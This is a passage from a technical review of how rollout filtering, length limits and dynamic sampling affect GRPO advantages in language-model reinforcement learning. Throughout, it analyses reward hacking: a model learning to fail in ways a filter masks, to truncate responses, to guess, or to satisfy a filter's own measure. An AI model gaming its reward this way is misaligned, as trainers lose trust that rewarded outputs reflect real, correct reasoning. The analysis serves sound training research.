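| MMLU-Redux (500) | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | 4,973 → 5,240 |

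Parekh and Goyal summarise these results as reductions of 11% to 100%, but most of the evidence comes from LiveCodeBench, where the number of responses with high scores fell from 35 to 10. The 100% reduction on GSM8K is a drop from three responses to none, and on MMLU-Redux the count fell from eight to four. The ToolUse confidence intervals overlap. The filter may not have caused the five-point rise in GSM8K accuracy, given how few of the GRPO model's responses had tails by this measure.

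On LiveCodeBench, which model is more accurate depends on how accuracy is measured. When the final models always chose the most probable token, the ProFIL model solved 24 problems and the GRPO model 28. The ProFIL model scored higher when tokens were sampled, but those scores are the highest reached during training, in checks made every 20 steps with four samples per problem. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, and a difference of four problems could easily be chance, so neither result is strong evidence about accuracy. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge the conflict. They also trained only once per condition, so the confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs.

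The most useful control is a length penalty. Parekh and Goyal trained a model with GRPO on the same programming problems and subtracted 0.000025 from the reward for every character, or 0.3 for a 12,000-character response. This model wrote the shortest responses, at 11,349 characters, but its tail rate rose to 37.4%. Its greedy accuracy was 22.9%. Evidently a model can shorten its responses without stopping at the answer. This was again a single run with one penalty strength.

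The tail rate comes from the same probe that shaped training, so Parekh and Goyal also looked for evidence that didn't depend on the probe. Using a written rubric and no probe scores, GPT-4.1 judged 49% of the LiveCodeBench responses from the GRPO model and 73% of those from the ProFIL model to be free of such padding. In side-by-side comparisons, a judge picked the GRPO response as more padded 71% of the time on GSM8K but only 57% on LiveCodeBench, a modest margin for the domain with the clearest drop in tail rate. More persuasively, the GRPO model restarted a finished derivation under a heading such as "Approach" or "Solution" in 31 of 43 high-tail responses, while none of the 131 ProFIL responses did this.

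Parekh and Goyal sorted LiveCodeBench responses from the GRPO model by probe score. The top third was about 33% accurate and the bottom third about 9%. Suppose a filter keeps half the rollouts, and the kept and flagged halves have accuracies of 9% and 33%. Then $q = 0.5$, $a = 0.09$ and $p = 0.21$. Ordinary GRPO would push towards tails with a strength of 0.24, and a late filter would still push towards them with a strength of 0.12. Zeroing the reward before computing the statistics, as ProFIL does, would reverse the direction. ProFIL's zero-and-drop would push away from tails with a strength of 0.045, and zero-and-keep with 0.09.

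The 33% and 9% figures are computed across responses to different problems, while GRPO compares responses to the same problem. If tails are more common on easy problems, which the model tends to solve anyway, the gap within a group would be smaller and could even be zero.

About two thirds of those high-scoring responses were also wrong. ProFIL doesn't check correctness before it flags a rollout, so a wrong rollout with a high score gets an advantage of 0 instead of a negative one, which is the loophole described above. Parekh and Goyal did not compare ProFIL with the other three treatments, so their experiments don't show how much the loophole matters or whether zero-and-keep would have done better.

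The push also weakens as tails become rarer. In a calculation on saved LiveCodeBench checkpoints, a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged 59% of rollouts at one checkpoint and 13% at a later one. The formula would give a push of $0.59a$ at the first and $0.13a$ at the second.

### The case against excluding rollouts

Some practitioners think trainers shouldn't exclude rollouts at all. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues this mainly against DAPO's Overlong Filtering, which drops responses that hit the length limit. Nobody filters a model's responses this way once it is in use, so the filter trains the model on a different distribution from the one users will see. kalomaze argues that if a response is undesirable, its reward should reflect that, because masking the response puts no pressure on the model to change.

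In the blog post, kalomaze also objects to the order of operations in DAPO, which counts truncated responses towards the group mean and then excludes them from the loss. In kalomaze's view, this introduces two biases that can interact unpredictably.

The main example is Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. Its developers called overlong filtering essential to stability, but later found that benchmark scores fell while training rewards rose. They attributed this to small batches and reported that using 128 prompts per batch instead of 32 largely solved it. kalomaze finds the same plots much less clear and suspects that the filter is the cause, because harder problems need longer reasoning, but concedes that there are too many confounding factors to prove this.

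The remark about pressure is exactly right for an early filter, at least when the accuracy of the kept rollouts is held fixed. It is too mild for a late filter on tails, which can reward what it flags, and it is wrong for both zero-and-drop and DAPO's filter. A truncated response without a final answer has a reward of 0, so $b = 0$ and $p = qa$. The late filter's push is then $a - qa = a(1-q)$, the same as for zero-and-drop, and it discourages truncation. This pressure comes from the inconsistency that kalomaze objects to, and it would disappear if DAPO also left the truncated responses out of the mean.

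Filtering out truncated responses seems less likely to hurt learning on hard problems than filtering out responses with long tails. Dropping a response that never reached an answer only removes a penalty, but a tail filter also removes correct responses. If the model solves a hard problem only in rollouts with long tails, the filter may remove every correct example for that problem.

I think kalomaze is largely right about the mismatch between training and use, because as long as a flagged rollout gets an advantage of 0 and an ordinary failure gets a negative one, the model can improve its average by failing in ways that the filter removes. The blog post recommends fine-tuning the model on short solutions first, lowering the reward for long responses, or keeping truncated responses as failures. The last option is zero-and-keep, which trains the model to be both correct and unflagged. For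 truncation, this matches the accuracy a user would see under the same length limit, but for tails it doesn't, because a correct answer with a long tail is still correct. A trainer who uses zero-and-keep on tails is choosing to give up some accuracy for brevity where the two conflict.

### Experiments on masking truncated responses

The nearest direct test of these treatments is in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (May 2025), which compared three ways of handling truncated responses, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each batch had 256 prompts with 16 responses each, and responses were limited to 8,000 tokens. In the main run from the same starting model, that limit initially cut off about 40% of responses.

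The first condition had no mask, so truncated responses counted as failures, as in zero-and-keep. The second, Adv-Mask-After, used a late filter, and the third, Adv-Mask-Before, used an early one. With 40% of responses truncated, $q$ is 0.6, and the derivation gives a push against truncation equal to $a$ with no mask, $0.4a$ with the late filter and 0 with the early filter.

| Condition | Predicted push against truncation | Share of truncated responses | Overall training accuracy | Accuracy of finished responses |
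|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | $a$ | fell the most | rose | fell sharply early on |
| Late filter | $0.4a$ | in between | rose | fell sharply early on |
| Early filter | 0 | rose steadily | fell | kept rising |

The order is as predicted. The loophole seems to cause the rise under the early filter, since a wrong answer that finishes gets a negative advantage and one that hits the limit gets 0. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* calls this a form of reward hacking. It also writes expected reward as the probability of finishing times the accuracy of finished responses, which is $qa$ in the notation used here, and an early filter trains only the accuracy.

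The gain in finished responses did not carry over to a longer limit. When the researchers tested the models on AIME 2024 with a 32,000-token limit, which avoids most truncation, all three conditions reached the same accuracy. They suggest that a smaller effective batch may have hurt the early filter, because it discarded more and more responses. In the main run, without a mask, the average response shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy.

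A month later, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reported a different result for short limits. Overlong filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000, and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, training went better without it. The paper attributes this pattern to noise in the rewards. With a short limit, a negative reward often falls on reasoning that was going well, and this happens less as the limit grows. The two teams started from different models, which may account for their opposite results at 8,000 tokens.

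*Part I* found a similar pattern with two versions of Qwen3-8B. The filter improved results substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. At the longer limit, many truncated responses were repeating themselves or failing to stop, which left few good attempts for the filter to protect. Responses at that limit also grew longer with the filter than without it, as we would expect from weaker pressure against truncation. At 8,000 tokens, though, the filter led to shorter responses, which the derivation doesn't predict. The share of truncated responses that repeated themselves without stopping also fell with the filter, although it never penalised them directly.

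In *DAPO*, adding Overlong Filtering to plain GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Adding the length penalty in a later step raised it from 38% to 41%. However, according to documentation for the verl training library quoted by kalomaze, most of the experiments in *DAPO*, including the best one, ran without the filter because it overlapped with the penalty. The derivation shows that the two do overlap, since both discourage truncation, but the penalty also separates short correct responses from long ones, which the filter can't do.

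The effect of masking truncated responses depends largely on why they reach the length limit. In one of Verma's runs, a large share of the good rollouts were long enough to reach it. Masking truncated responses therefore discarded most of the batch and left too few rollouts per group for their rewards to differ, so the reward stopped rising. The loss did not show the cause. Verma fixed the run by raising the length limit.

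A truncated response can also contain useful results. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives an example in which each response has to answer three questions. Four responses answer zero, one, two and one of them correctly before the length limit, so their rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These rewards differ enough to train on, but only if the verifier accepts partial responses and the trainer keeps them in the loss.

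*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains agents to do research with tools, excludes a rollout from the loss if it fails only because it ran out of tokens or turns, but keeps it in the group statistics. If the agent writes an invalid tool call, the trainer ends the rollout and treats it as a format violation. This distinction seems reasonable because an invalid call is a definite error, while an interrupted rollout might still have succeeded.

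None of these experiments shows how a late filter would affect tails. A truncated response without an answer already scores 0, so a late filter and zero-and-drop treat it the same way. For correct rollouts with tails, the two methods push in opposite directions (−0.3 and +0.075 in the example group). According to the derivation, setting the reward to zero before normalising is the better choice if the aim is to discourage tails. But then rollout 4 is the only one of the eight with a reward, so it gets the largest advantage possible in a group of this size, whether it solved the problem or guessed.

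## Short and lucky rollouts that remain after filtering

Setting the rewards of rollouts 1 to 3 to zero leaves rollout 4 as the only rewarded rollout in its group. A correct rollout's advantage is $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, which becomes $\sqrt{G-1}$ when $k = 1$. That is 2.65 in a group of 8 and 3.87 in a group of 16, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. If the trainer computes the statistics from only the $K$ rollouts that weren't flagged, the advantage is $\sqrt{K-1}$, or 2 in the example. Code that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gives slightly smaller values. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives 2.47 for a single success among eight.

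The group's total absolute advantage is no larger than that of an evenly split group, because its $\sigma$ is smaller, but all of the positive advantage now comes from one rollout.

### How a tail filter favours guesses

A rollout that guesses has no trailing tokens to flag, so it passes the filter more easily than one that solves the problem and then checks the answer at length. Suppose a model answers a four-option question by reasoning half the time and guessing the other half. Reasoning is right 80% of the time and guessing 25%. The filter flags only correct reasoned rollouts, and it flags three quarters of them, as in the example group. Flagged rollouts get a reward of zero.

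| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts with a reward | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| Groups of eight with exactly one rewarded rollout | 2.3% | 30% |
| Guesses among the rewarded rollouts | 24% | 56% |

A large advantage for a lucky guess doesn't mean that training favours guessing, because failed guesses get negative advantages. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) shows that in large groups the average advantage of a rollout with sound reasoning approaches

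$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of rollouts that reason soundly, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates at which sound and unsound reasoning reach the correct answer. In the four-option example $\alpha-\beta$ is 0.55, so unfiltered GRPO clearly prefers reasoning.

The filter cuts the rate at which reasoning earns a reward from 80% to 20%, below the 25% for guessing. If the trainer treats flagged rollouts as failures, the average advantage of reasoning minus that of guessing, before division by $\sigma$, is −0.05, so training favours guessing. If the trainer gives flagged rollouts an advantage of zero, as ProFIL does, the gap is +0.085, so training still favours reasoning, but by less than a sixth as much as without the filter.

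These rates are invented, and the link from filtering to guessing is inferred, not measured. The link also depends heavily on the answer format. For an AIME answer, where a blind guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the filter would have to flag more than 99.8% of correct solutions before guessing became the better strategy.

Still, many correct rollouts in real runs contain poor reasoning. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a blind human audit of 100 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter GRPO model had answered correctly, which found spurious reasoning in 32%. *FAPO* (2025) used a language model judge and found flaws in 20% to 40% of correct rollouts across several models. In its simulated training experiment, the share of correct rollouts with flaws stayed near 30% while accuracy rose, so ordinary training seems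 neither to remove flawed reasoning nor to make it spread to most correct rollouts.

### The spurious advantage

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, study lucky answers in GRPO without a tail filter. They split the probability of a correct answer into two parts:

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability of solving the problem by reasoning, and $p_g$ is the probability of being right in any other way. The share of correct answers that come from reasoning is $p_r/p$, and Wang and colleagues call the rest of the learning signal the spurious advantage. If a model solves a four-option question by reasoning 5% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, 17% of its correct answers come from reasoning. If it solves the question by reasoning 25% of the time, the share is 57%, so Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they say the share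 is small whenever $p_r$ is comparable to the guess rate.

They also argue that the problem reaches supposedly open-ended mathematics. Of the 7,399 training problems in the MATH dataset whose answers they could parse, they classify 55.95% as bounded, meaning that a random answer of the right type is correct at least 0.5% of the time. That share depends heavily on the threshold. Problems whose answers are integers from −100 to 100 make up 23% of the total, and a random guess at one is right once in 201 tries, or 0.498%, which reaches 0.5% only after rounding. Without these problems, the bounded share would be 33%. The listed guess rates average about 1.5% over all the problems.

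Wang and colleagues also report that sampling uniformly from the ten most common answers scores 20.6%. This must be the share of problems whose answer is among those ten, not the accuracy of a single guess, since always answering "2" scores 2.69%. One random pick from the ten would be right about 2% of the time. But if ten rollouts in a group each tried a different one of these answers, one of them would be right on about a fifth of the problems, and it could be the only rollout left after filtering.

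Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout the same advantage and scales the wrong ones so that the group still sums to zero:

$$\hat A_{\text{correct}} = c, \qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}} = -c\,\frac{k}{G-k}$$

With $c = 1$, a lone success among eight gets +1 instead of +2.65, but a lone failure gets −7 instead of −2.65, so the rule moves the extreme value from lone successes to lone failures. In the identity from Bay and Yearick, SignBalance replaces the multiplier $\sigma$ with $k/G$. The multiplier is then 0.125 for a group with one success and 0.875 for a group with seven, whereas GRPO gives both 0.33. Training therefore shifts towards problems the model already solves.

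Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with 16 rollouts per problem. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Answer type | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | open | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| MATH-500 | open | 56.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Minerva-Math | open | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| OlympiadBench | open | 7.1 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| MMLU-math | bounded | 52.9 | 55.9 | 54.1 |
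| SAT-Math | bounded | 65.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| AQuA | bounded | 29.5 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| AMC | bounded | 6.0 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Average | | 34.2 | 36.3 | 36.6 |

SignBalance beats GRPO on all four bounded benchmarks, as the theory predicts, but loses on GSM8K and MATH-500. The three-point loss on MATH-500 matters because that test most resembles the training data. The gains on SAT-Math and AMC are probably only four questions each, since the reported percentages match tests of 64 and 83 questions. Wang and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint by its average score on these same benchmarks.

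The explanation is less well supported than the scores. DAPO keeps the advantages that SignBalance is meant to correct, yet comes within 0.4 points of it. Another variant gave every correct rollout an advantage of +2.5 and every wrong one −1, and it averaged 35.1%, still above GRPO. If large advantages for correct answers were the main problem, that variant should have done badly. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance raised the average from 42.8% to 43.8% on a suite of mostly open-answer tests, where guessing should matter least. A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with SignBalance averaged 37.8% on six question-answering benchmarks, against 36.4% for the best competing agent.

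Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They show that when the true success rate is below $1/G$, a correct answer's normalised advantage is on average too small. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, dividing by the true standard deviation would give a correct answer an advantage of $\sqrt{0.95/0.05} = 4.36$, but no rollout in a group of eight can get more than 2.65. Their method, which gives hard problems extra weight, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks.

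The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues treat every correct answer as a real success, which is reasonable for open-ended mathematics, while Wang and colleagues worry about formats where a correct answer may be a guess. The only correct rollout left in a group after filtering should get a large advantage if it is a rare solution and a small one if it is a lucky guess at a multiple-choice letter, but we can't distinguish these cases from the reward alone.

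### Keeping the shortest rollouts on purpose

GFPO, the early filter from the previous section, keeps either the $k$ shortest rollouts or the $k$ with the most reward per token. When short rollouts are mostly right, this teaches the model to be brief. In the following group, the four short rollouts are guesses, mostly wrong, and the four long ones are worked attempts. Wrong answers get −1 so that reward per token can rank them.

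| Length in tokens | Result | All eight | Four shortest | Four with most reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | wrong guess | −0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 250 | wrong guess | −0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 300 | right guess | +1.29 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 350 | wrong guess | −0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 900 | right, worked | +1.29 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 1,000 | right, worked | +1.29 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 1,100 | wrong, worked | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
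| 1,200 | wrong, worked | −0.77 | 0 | −1.73 |

With all eight rollouts, the advantages total +1.03 for the worked attempts and −1.03 for the guesses, so GRPO favours working the problem out. Keeping only the four shortest brings both totals to zero, so training favours neither approach overall, even though the lucky guess has the largest advantage in its column. Ranking by reward per token favours guessing, with totals of +0.58 for the guesses and −0.58 for the worked attempts, because it drops the failed guesses and keeps a failed worked attempt.

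The published GFPO runs were far from this situation. Phi-4-reasoning already solved most of its problems, and its longer responses tended to be the wrong ones. These are some of the results that *Sample More to Think Less* reports after 100 training steps:

| Rule | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 64.2% | 10,900 |
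| GRPO | 72.1% | 72.4% | 14,800 |
| Shortest 6 of 8 | 72.7% | 69.2% | 14,700 |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 73.4% | 70.2% | 13,900 |
| Shortest 4 of 24 | 72.3% | 70.3% | 13,000 |
| Most reward per token, 8 of 16 | 71.7% | 69.5% | 12,000 |
| Shortest 4 to 8 of 16, by difficulty | 72.9% | 70.8% | 12,800 |

GFPO roughly preserved average accuracy, and the paper's significance test found no difference from GRPO. On AIME 2025, however, all nine GFPO variants scored below GRPO, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the test could easily miss a real loss of that size. The nine results aren't independent, though, because they are all compared with the same GRPO run. The variant that keeps more rollouts on harder problems had the smallest loss, which fits the idea that hard problems need some of the long solutions that the filter removes.

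Selecting for length also shortens more than the ends of responses. When GPT-4o labelled the parts of AIME 2025 responses, the variant that kept the shortest 8 of 24 rollouts had reduced solution text from 8,300 tokens to 6,600 and verification from 3,100 to 2,300. About two thirds of that reduction came from the solutions, and the text removed from them could have been useless detours or useful exploration.

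*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* later re-tested this method on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, keeping the shortest 8 of 16 rollouts, and did not reproduce the shortening. Responses became longer than in the DAPO baseline, especially late in training. They looked shorter early on only because the code logged the average length after filtering, a mistake any filtered run could repeat.

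The paper suggests that the filter discards long wrong responses, which training needs to penalise. That is plausible, but a difference in setup may also matter. The original runs included a length-aware reward and a KL penalty, both of which discourage long responses outside the kept subset, while the re-test's standard recipe had neither. An early filter doesn't by itself discourage the trait it flags, so much of GFPO's effect may depend on that reward and penalty.

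### Keeping short rollouts by accident

A trainer can unintentionally select rollouts by length. Asynchronous systems generate rollouts continuously and update the model as soon as enough have finished, and short rollouts finish first. In the GFPO example, a group built from the first four rollouts to finish would match the "four shortest" column.

*SortedRL* (2026) describes this bias in systems that start more rollouts than they need and stop the slow ones. A related bias arises between prompts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that training on rollouts in the order they finished filled the early batches with short, easy tasks and left the hard ones for later, which made training unstable. MiniMax's scheduler now takes finished rollouts only from a sliding window covering 30% of the queue, so slow tasks can't fall far behind. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) report also describes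 short samples filling the early batches. DeepSeek's system can discard some of these samples and limit how many rollouts each dataset has running at once.

A bias between prompts changes what the model trains on, but not the advantages within each group. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) found little such bias in two asynchronous runs, where every task's step count stayed within two of the median. Its system waits for whole groups to finish, so that result is not evidence about length selection within a group.

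An age limit can remove the long rollouts from a group and keep the short ones. In *GLM-5* (2026), the trainer discards a rollout if the model has been updated too many times since the rollout began, and long rollouts are the most likely to exceed that limit. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) removes the whole group whenever one of its rollouts is too old, which protects the advantages from this selection but discards more rollouts. If each of eight rollouts has a 10% chance of being too old, independently of the others, only about 43% of groups remain, and prompts that need long answers lose the most groups.

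The cleanest solution is to wait until every rollout in a group has finished. *ARC* (2026) does this because statistics from part of a group generally give different advantages. When *Neos* (2026) has more finished rollouts than it needs, it keeps the success and the failure with the lowest index numbers, then fills the remaining places by index, not by finishing time. This avoids favoring quick rollouts, but guaranteeing one success means that some of these groups will contain only one.

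### Choosing rollouts by reward

Xu and colleagues' method, which selects rollouts for high reward variance, affects a lone surviving success differently. It keeps every correct rollout when there are too few to fill half the places. If one of 64 rollouts succeeds and 16 are kept, the success gets an advantage of 3.87 when rewards are normalised within the subset, compared with 7.94 in the full group. The method selects only on reward, so it doesn't favour guesses over solutions.

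Discarding correct rollouts to balance a group seems to be a mistake. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tested this on prompts that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least half the time, for example by reducing a group of five correct and three wrong rollouts to three of each. Average accuracy fell from 34.5% to 33.2%, and the time per step barely changed.

Selecting for good reasoning also has limits. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) sampled 4, 8, 12 or 16 rollouts and kept four, using a model that scores reasoning steps. Accuracy rose with the number sampled and then fell, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. When the scores affected only the choice among correct rollouts, accuracy didn't start to fall until after 12. A strict filter evidently selects rollouts that satisfy its own measure, and a tail filter could likewise select guesses that satisfy its measure.

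### Remedies for oversized advantages

Several rules reduce a lone survivor's advantage. The table applies them to groups of eight.

| Rule | Only correct rollout | Correct rollout in an even split | Only wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | +1 | −2.65 |
| Cap at 2 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| No division by $\sigma$ | +0.875 | +0.5 | −0.875 |
| SignBalance | +1 | +1 | −7 |

The simplest change is to cap the advantage. This has to be a separate step because PPO's clip limits only the probability ratio. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) includes such a cap when training a small model that drafts text for a larger one. A cap limits the damage from a single lucky rollout, but it also weakens the training signal from a rare real solution. With a cap of 2, the advantages in a group of eight with one success sum to −0.65 instead of zero, while a cap of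 3 would never take effect in a group of that size.

Dropping the division by $\sigma$ reduces a lone survivor's weight from 2.65 to 1.75 times that of a correct rollout in an even split. This seems to reduce the weight of hard problems only slightly. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% contributed 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

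Dropping $\sigma$ helps more when rewards are graded. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* points out that if seven rewards are equal and the eighth is slightly higher, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of 2.47, the same as a lone success. With a length penalty, a correct rollout could get that advantage for being ten tokens shorter than seven equally long correct ones. Without the division, its advantage stays as small as the difference in reward. Dropping $\sigma$ is therefore the best first choice for recipes that filter or penalise length, though the learning rate may need adjusting.

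Requiring a minimum number of survivors helps only if the minimum counts rewarded rollouts. When *GLM-5*'s software environments crash, its trainer fills the group with copies of the valid rollouts if more than half remain, and otherwise drops the group. This rule would keep the example group, where five of eight rollouts pass the filter but only one of the five is correct. If one of the three copies needed to refill the group were of rollout 4, the correct one, the original and its copy would each have a lower advantage of 1.73, but their total would rise to 3.46.

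Requiring at least two rewarded rollouts per group would rule out lone survivors, but it would also discard many groups on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 83% of the groups of eight with any success have exactly one, so the trainer would discard them. *Orchard* (2026) instead keeps sampling until it can build a group with a suitable share of successes or reaches a limit. This keeps more hard problems in training but requires extra generation, and it makes the group's mean higher than the model's actual success rate.

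Larger groups can make lone survivors rarer or more common. In the four-option example after filtering, going from 8 to 16 rollouts cuts the share of groups with a lone survivor from 30% to 8%. On a problem with a 5% success rate, the same increase raises the share from 28% to 37%, and each lone survivor's advantage grows from 2.65 to 3.87. Both cases require twice as much compute for generation. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) found that GRPO improves with group size, mainly because fewer groups have identical rewards for every rollout. At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct rollout, compared with 44% of groups of sixteen.

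## Groups without reward differences and dynamic sampling

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from it. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and its rollouts are independent, the probability of such a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term covers groups that are all correct, and the second covers groups that are all wrong. With eight rollouts, the total is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, but 43% at $p = 0.1$ or $p = 0.9$. A filter that zeroes rewards lowers the effective success rate, so it also changes which prompts the model learns from.

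### How common silent groups are

In their July 2026 paper, Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Bay and Yearick also drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, and 43% of those groups had no reward differences. Llama failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on all 64 for another 7.2%. Bay and Yearick assume that these 11.2% would produce no reward differences at any group size. This is a slight overestimate, since a problem with a 1% success rate would go unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time.

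Those figures describe a fixed model. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard GRPO training run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, in which 58.8% of 16,882 steps had no reward differences. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. At the steps without reward differences, only the KL penalty still acted on the model.

Groups without reward differences can be much more common on hard tasks. On the hardest visual Sudoku puzzles in *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), 99.7% of groups had no reward differences, in every case because all rollouts failed. Quadrupling the group size lowered that rate by only 0.5 percentage points. For a model first trained on easier puzzles, the rate was 54.7%, and the same increase in group size lowered it by 21.3 points.

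### What dynamic sampling changes

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups whose rollouts all have the same reward and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. If a share $s$ of groups is discarded, filling the batch takes about $1/(1-s)$ times as many prompts, or 1.8 times as many at the Big-Math rate of 44%.

The resulting batch consists mostly of prompts of medium difficulty. A prompt that the model solves half the time passes the filter in 99% of cases, and one that it solves 5% of the time passes in 34%. The discarded groups had no reward gradient, so removing them does not shift the expected gradient away from hard prompts. It only multiplies each sampled prompt's expected contribution by the same factor. The gradient is larger because groups with zero gradient no longer dilute the average, and less noisy because each update uses more mixed groups.

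Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, find that dynamic sampling introduces a bias. They prove that it multiplies the average advantage of correct responses by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of wrong responses by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$. For a success rate of $p = 0.1$ and a group size of $G = 8$, the factors are 1.00 and 1.92. They conclude that on hard prompts the model learns to avoid its observed mistakes instead of learning from its rare successes.

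The formulas are right, but I don't think the conclusion follows. No wrong response in a kept group gets a larger advantage than before. The average rises only because dynamic sampling removes wrong responses whose advantage was zero, and the advantages within each kept group still sum to zero.

Their remedy may work for another reason. It doubles the advantage of correct responses when fewer than half the group is correct. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 34.6% to 39.6%. After a tail filter, though, it could raise the advantage of the only remaining correct response from 2.65 to 5.29.

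Trainers usually limit how long they search for mixed groups. With the example settings in nano-verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running DAPO, the trainer samples 1,536 prompts at a time for a batch of 512 and stops after ten rounds. If 99.7% of groups were silent, as in the Sudoku example, ten rounds would yield about 46 usable groups. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter model to write database queries and sampled 12 times as many prompts as they needed. Typically only 1 to 15 of 192 groups had mixed rewards, so many places in the batch stayed empty.

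Dynamic sampling also tends to need more samples as the model improves, because the model gets every rollout right on more prompts. In a simulated run by Bay and Yearick that started from the Big-Math solve rates, dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many samples, though it also improved performance on the hardest quarter of prompts fastest.

### How a filter moves the silent groups

Suppose a filter flags a fraction $f$ of correct rollouts at random and sets their rewards to zero. The success rate that GRPO sees falls from $p$ to $p(1-f)$, and the probability of a silent group becomes

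$$[p(1-f)]^G + [1-p(1-f)]^G$$

The table uses groups of eight and a filter that flags half the correct rollouts. The last column gives the average of $\sigma$, counting silent groups as zero. In the group-standard-deviation identity, $\sigma$ multiplies the update.

| Prompt | Rewarded rollouts | Silent groups | Average $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($p = 0.9$) | 90% → 45% | 43% → 1% | 0.21 → 0.46 |
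| Hard ($p = 0.2$) | 20% → 10% | 17% → 43% | 0.34 → 0.21 |

Filtering reduces the hard prompt's average multiplier from 1.6 times the easy prompt's to less than half of it. If a trainer samples the two prompts equally often and discards groups without reward differences, filtering raises the easy prompt's share of the batch from 41% to 63%. When half the correct rollouts are flagged, groups without reward differences become more common for prompts the model solves less than two thirds of the time, and less common for the rest.

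The extra training on the easy prompt teaches the model little about solving it. After filtering, 55% of the prompt's rollouts have zero reward, and most of those (45 of the 55 percentage points) are correct answers that the filter flagged. If the trainer keeps them in the loss as failures, GRPO mainly compares correct answers that pass the filter with correct answers that don't.

Random flagging is the favourable case for easy prompts. If the filter instead flagged every correct rollout in half the groups and none in the others, the share of groups without reward differences would rise to 72% for the easy prompt and 58% for the hard one. Real filters probably fall between these cases, since some prompts lead to more checking than others.

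### Two groups that a filter can change

The first group has eight correct rollouts, three of them flagged. The second has four correct rollouts, all flagged, and four wrong ones. The table shows the rollouts' advantages under the four filter treatments described earlier.

| Treatment | Eight correct, three flagged | Four correct, all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-and-drop | five at +0.77, three at 0 | silent |
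| Zero-and-keep | five at +0.77, three at −1.29 | silent |
| Early filter | silent | silent |
| Late filter | silent | four wrong at −1, four flagged at 0 |

Without a filter, every advantage in the first group would be zero. Under zero-and-drop, the filtered rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so the five unflagged rollouts each get an advantage of +0.77, and no negative advantages remain to balance them.

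These five positive advantages contain some information, because they favour responses that passed the filter. But they also make everything in those responses more likely, including errors and habits. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar update without a filter in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They trained only on problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, and added zeros to the reward statistics so that correct rollouts got positive advantages. Five correct rollouts and three added zeros would give the same +0.77 as in the table.

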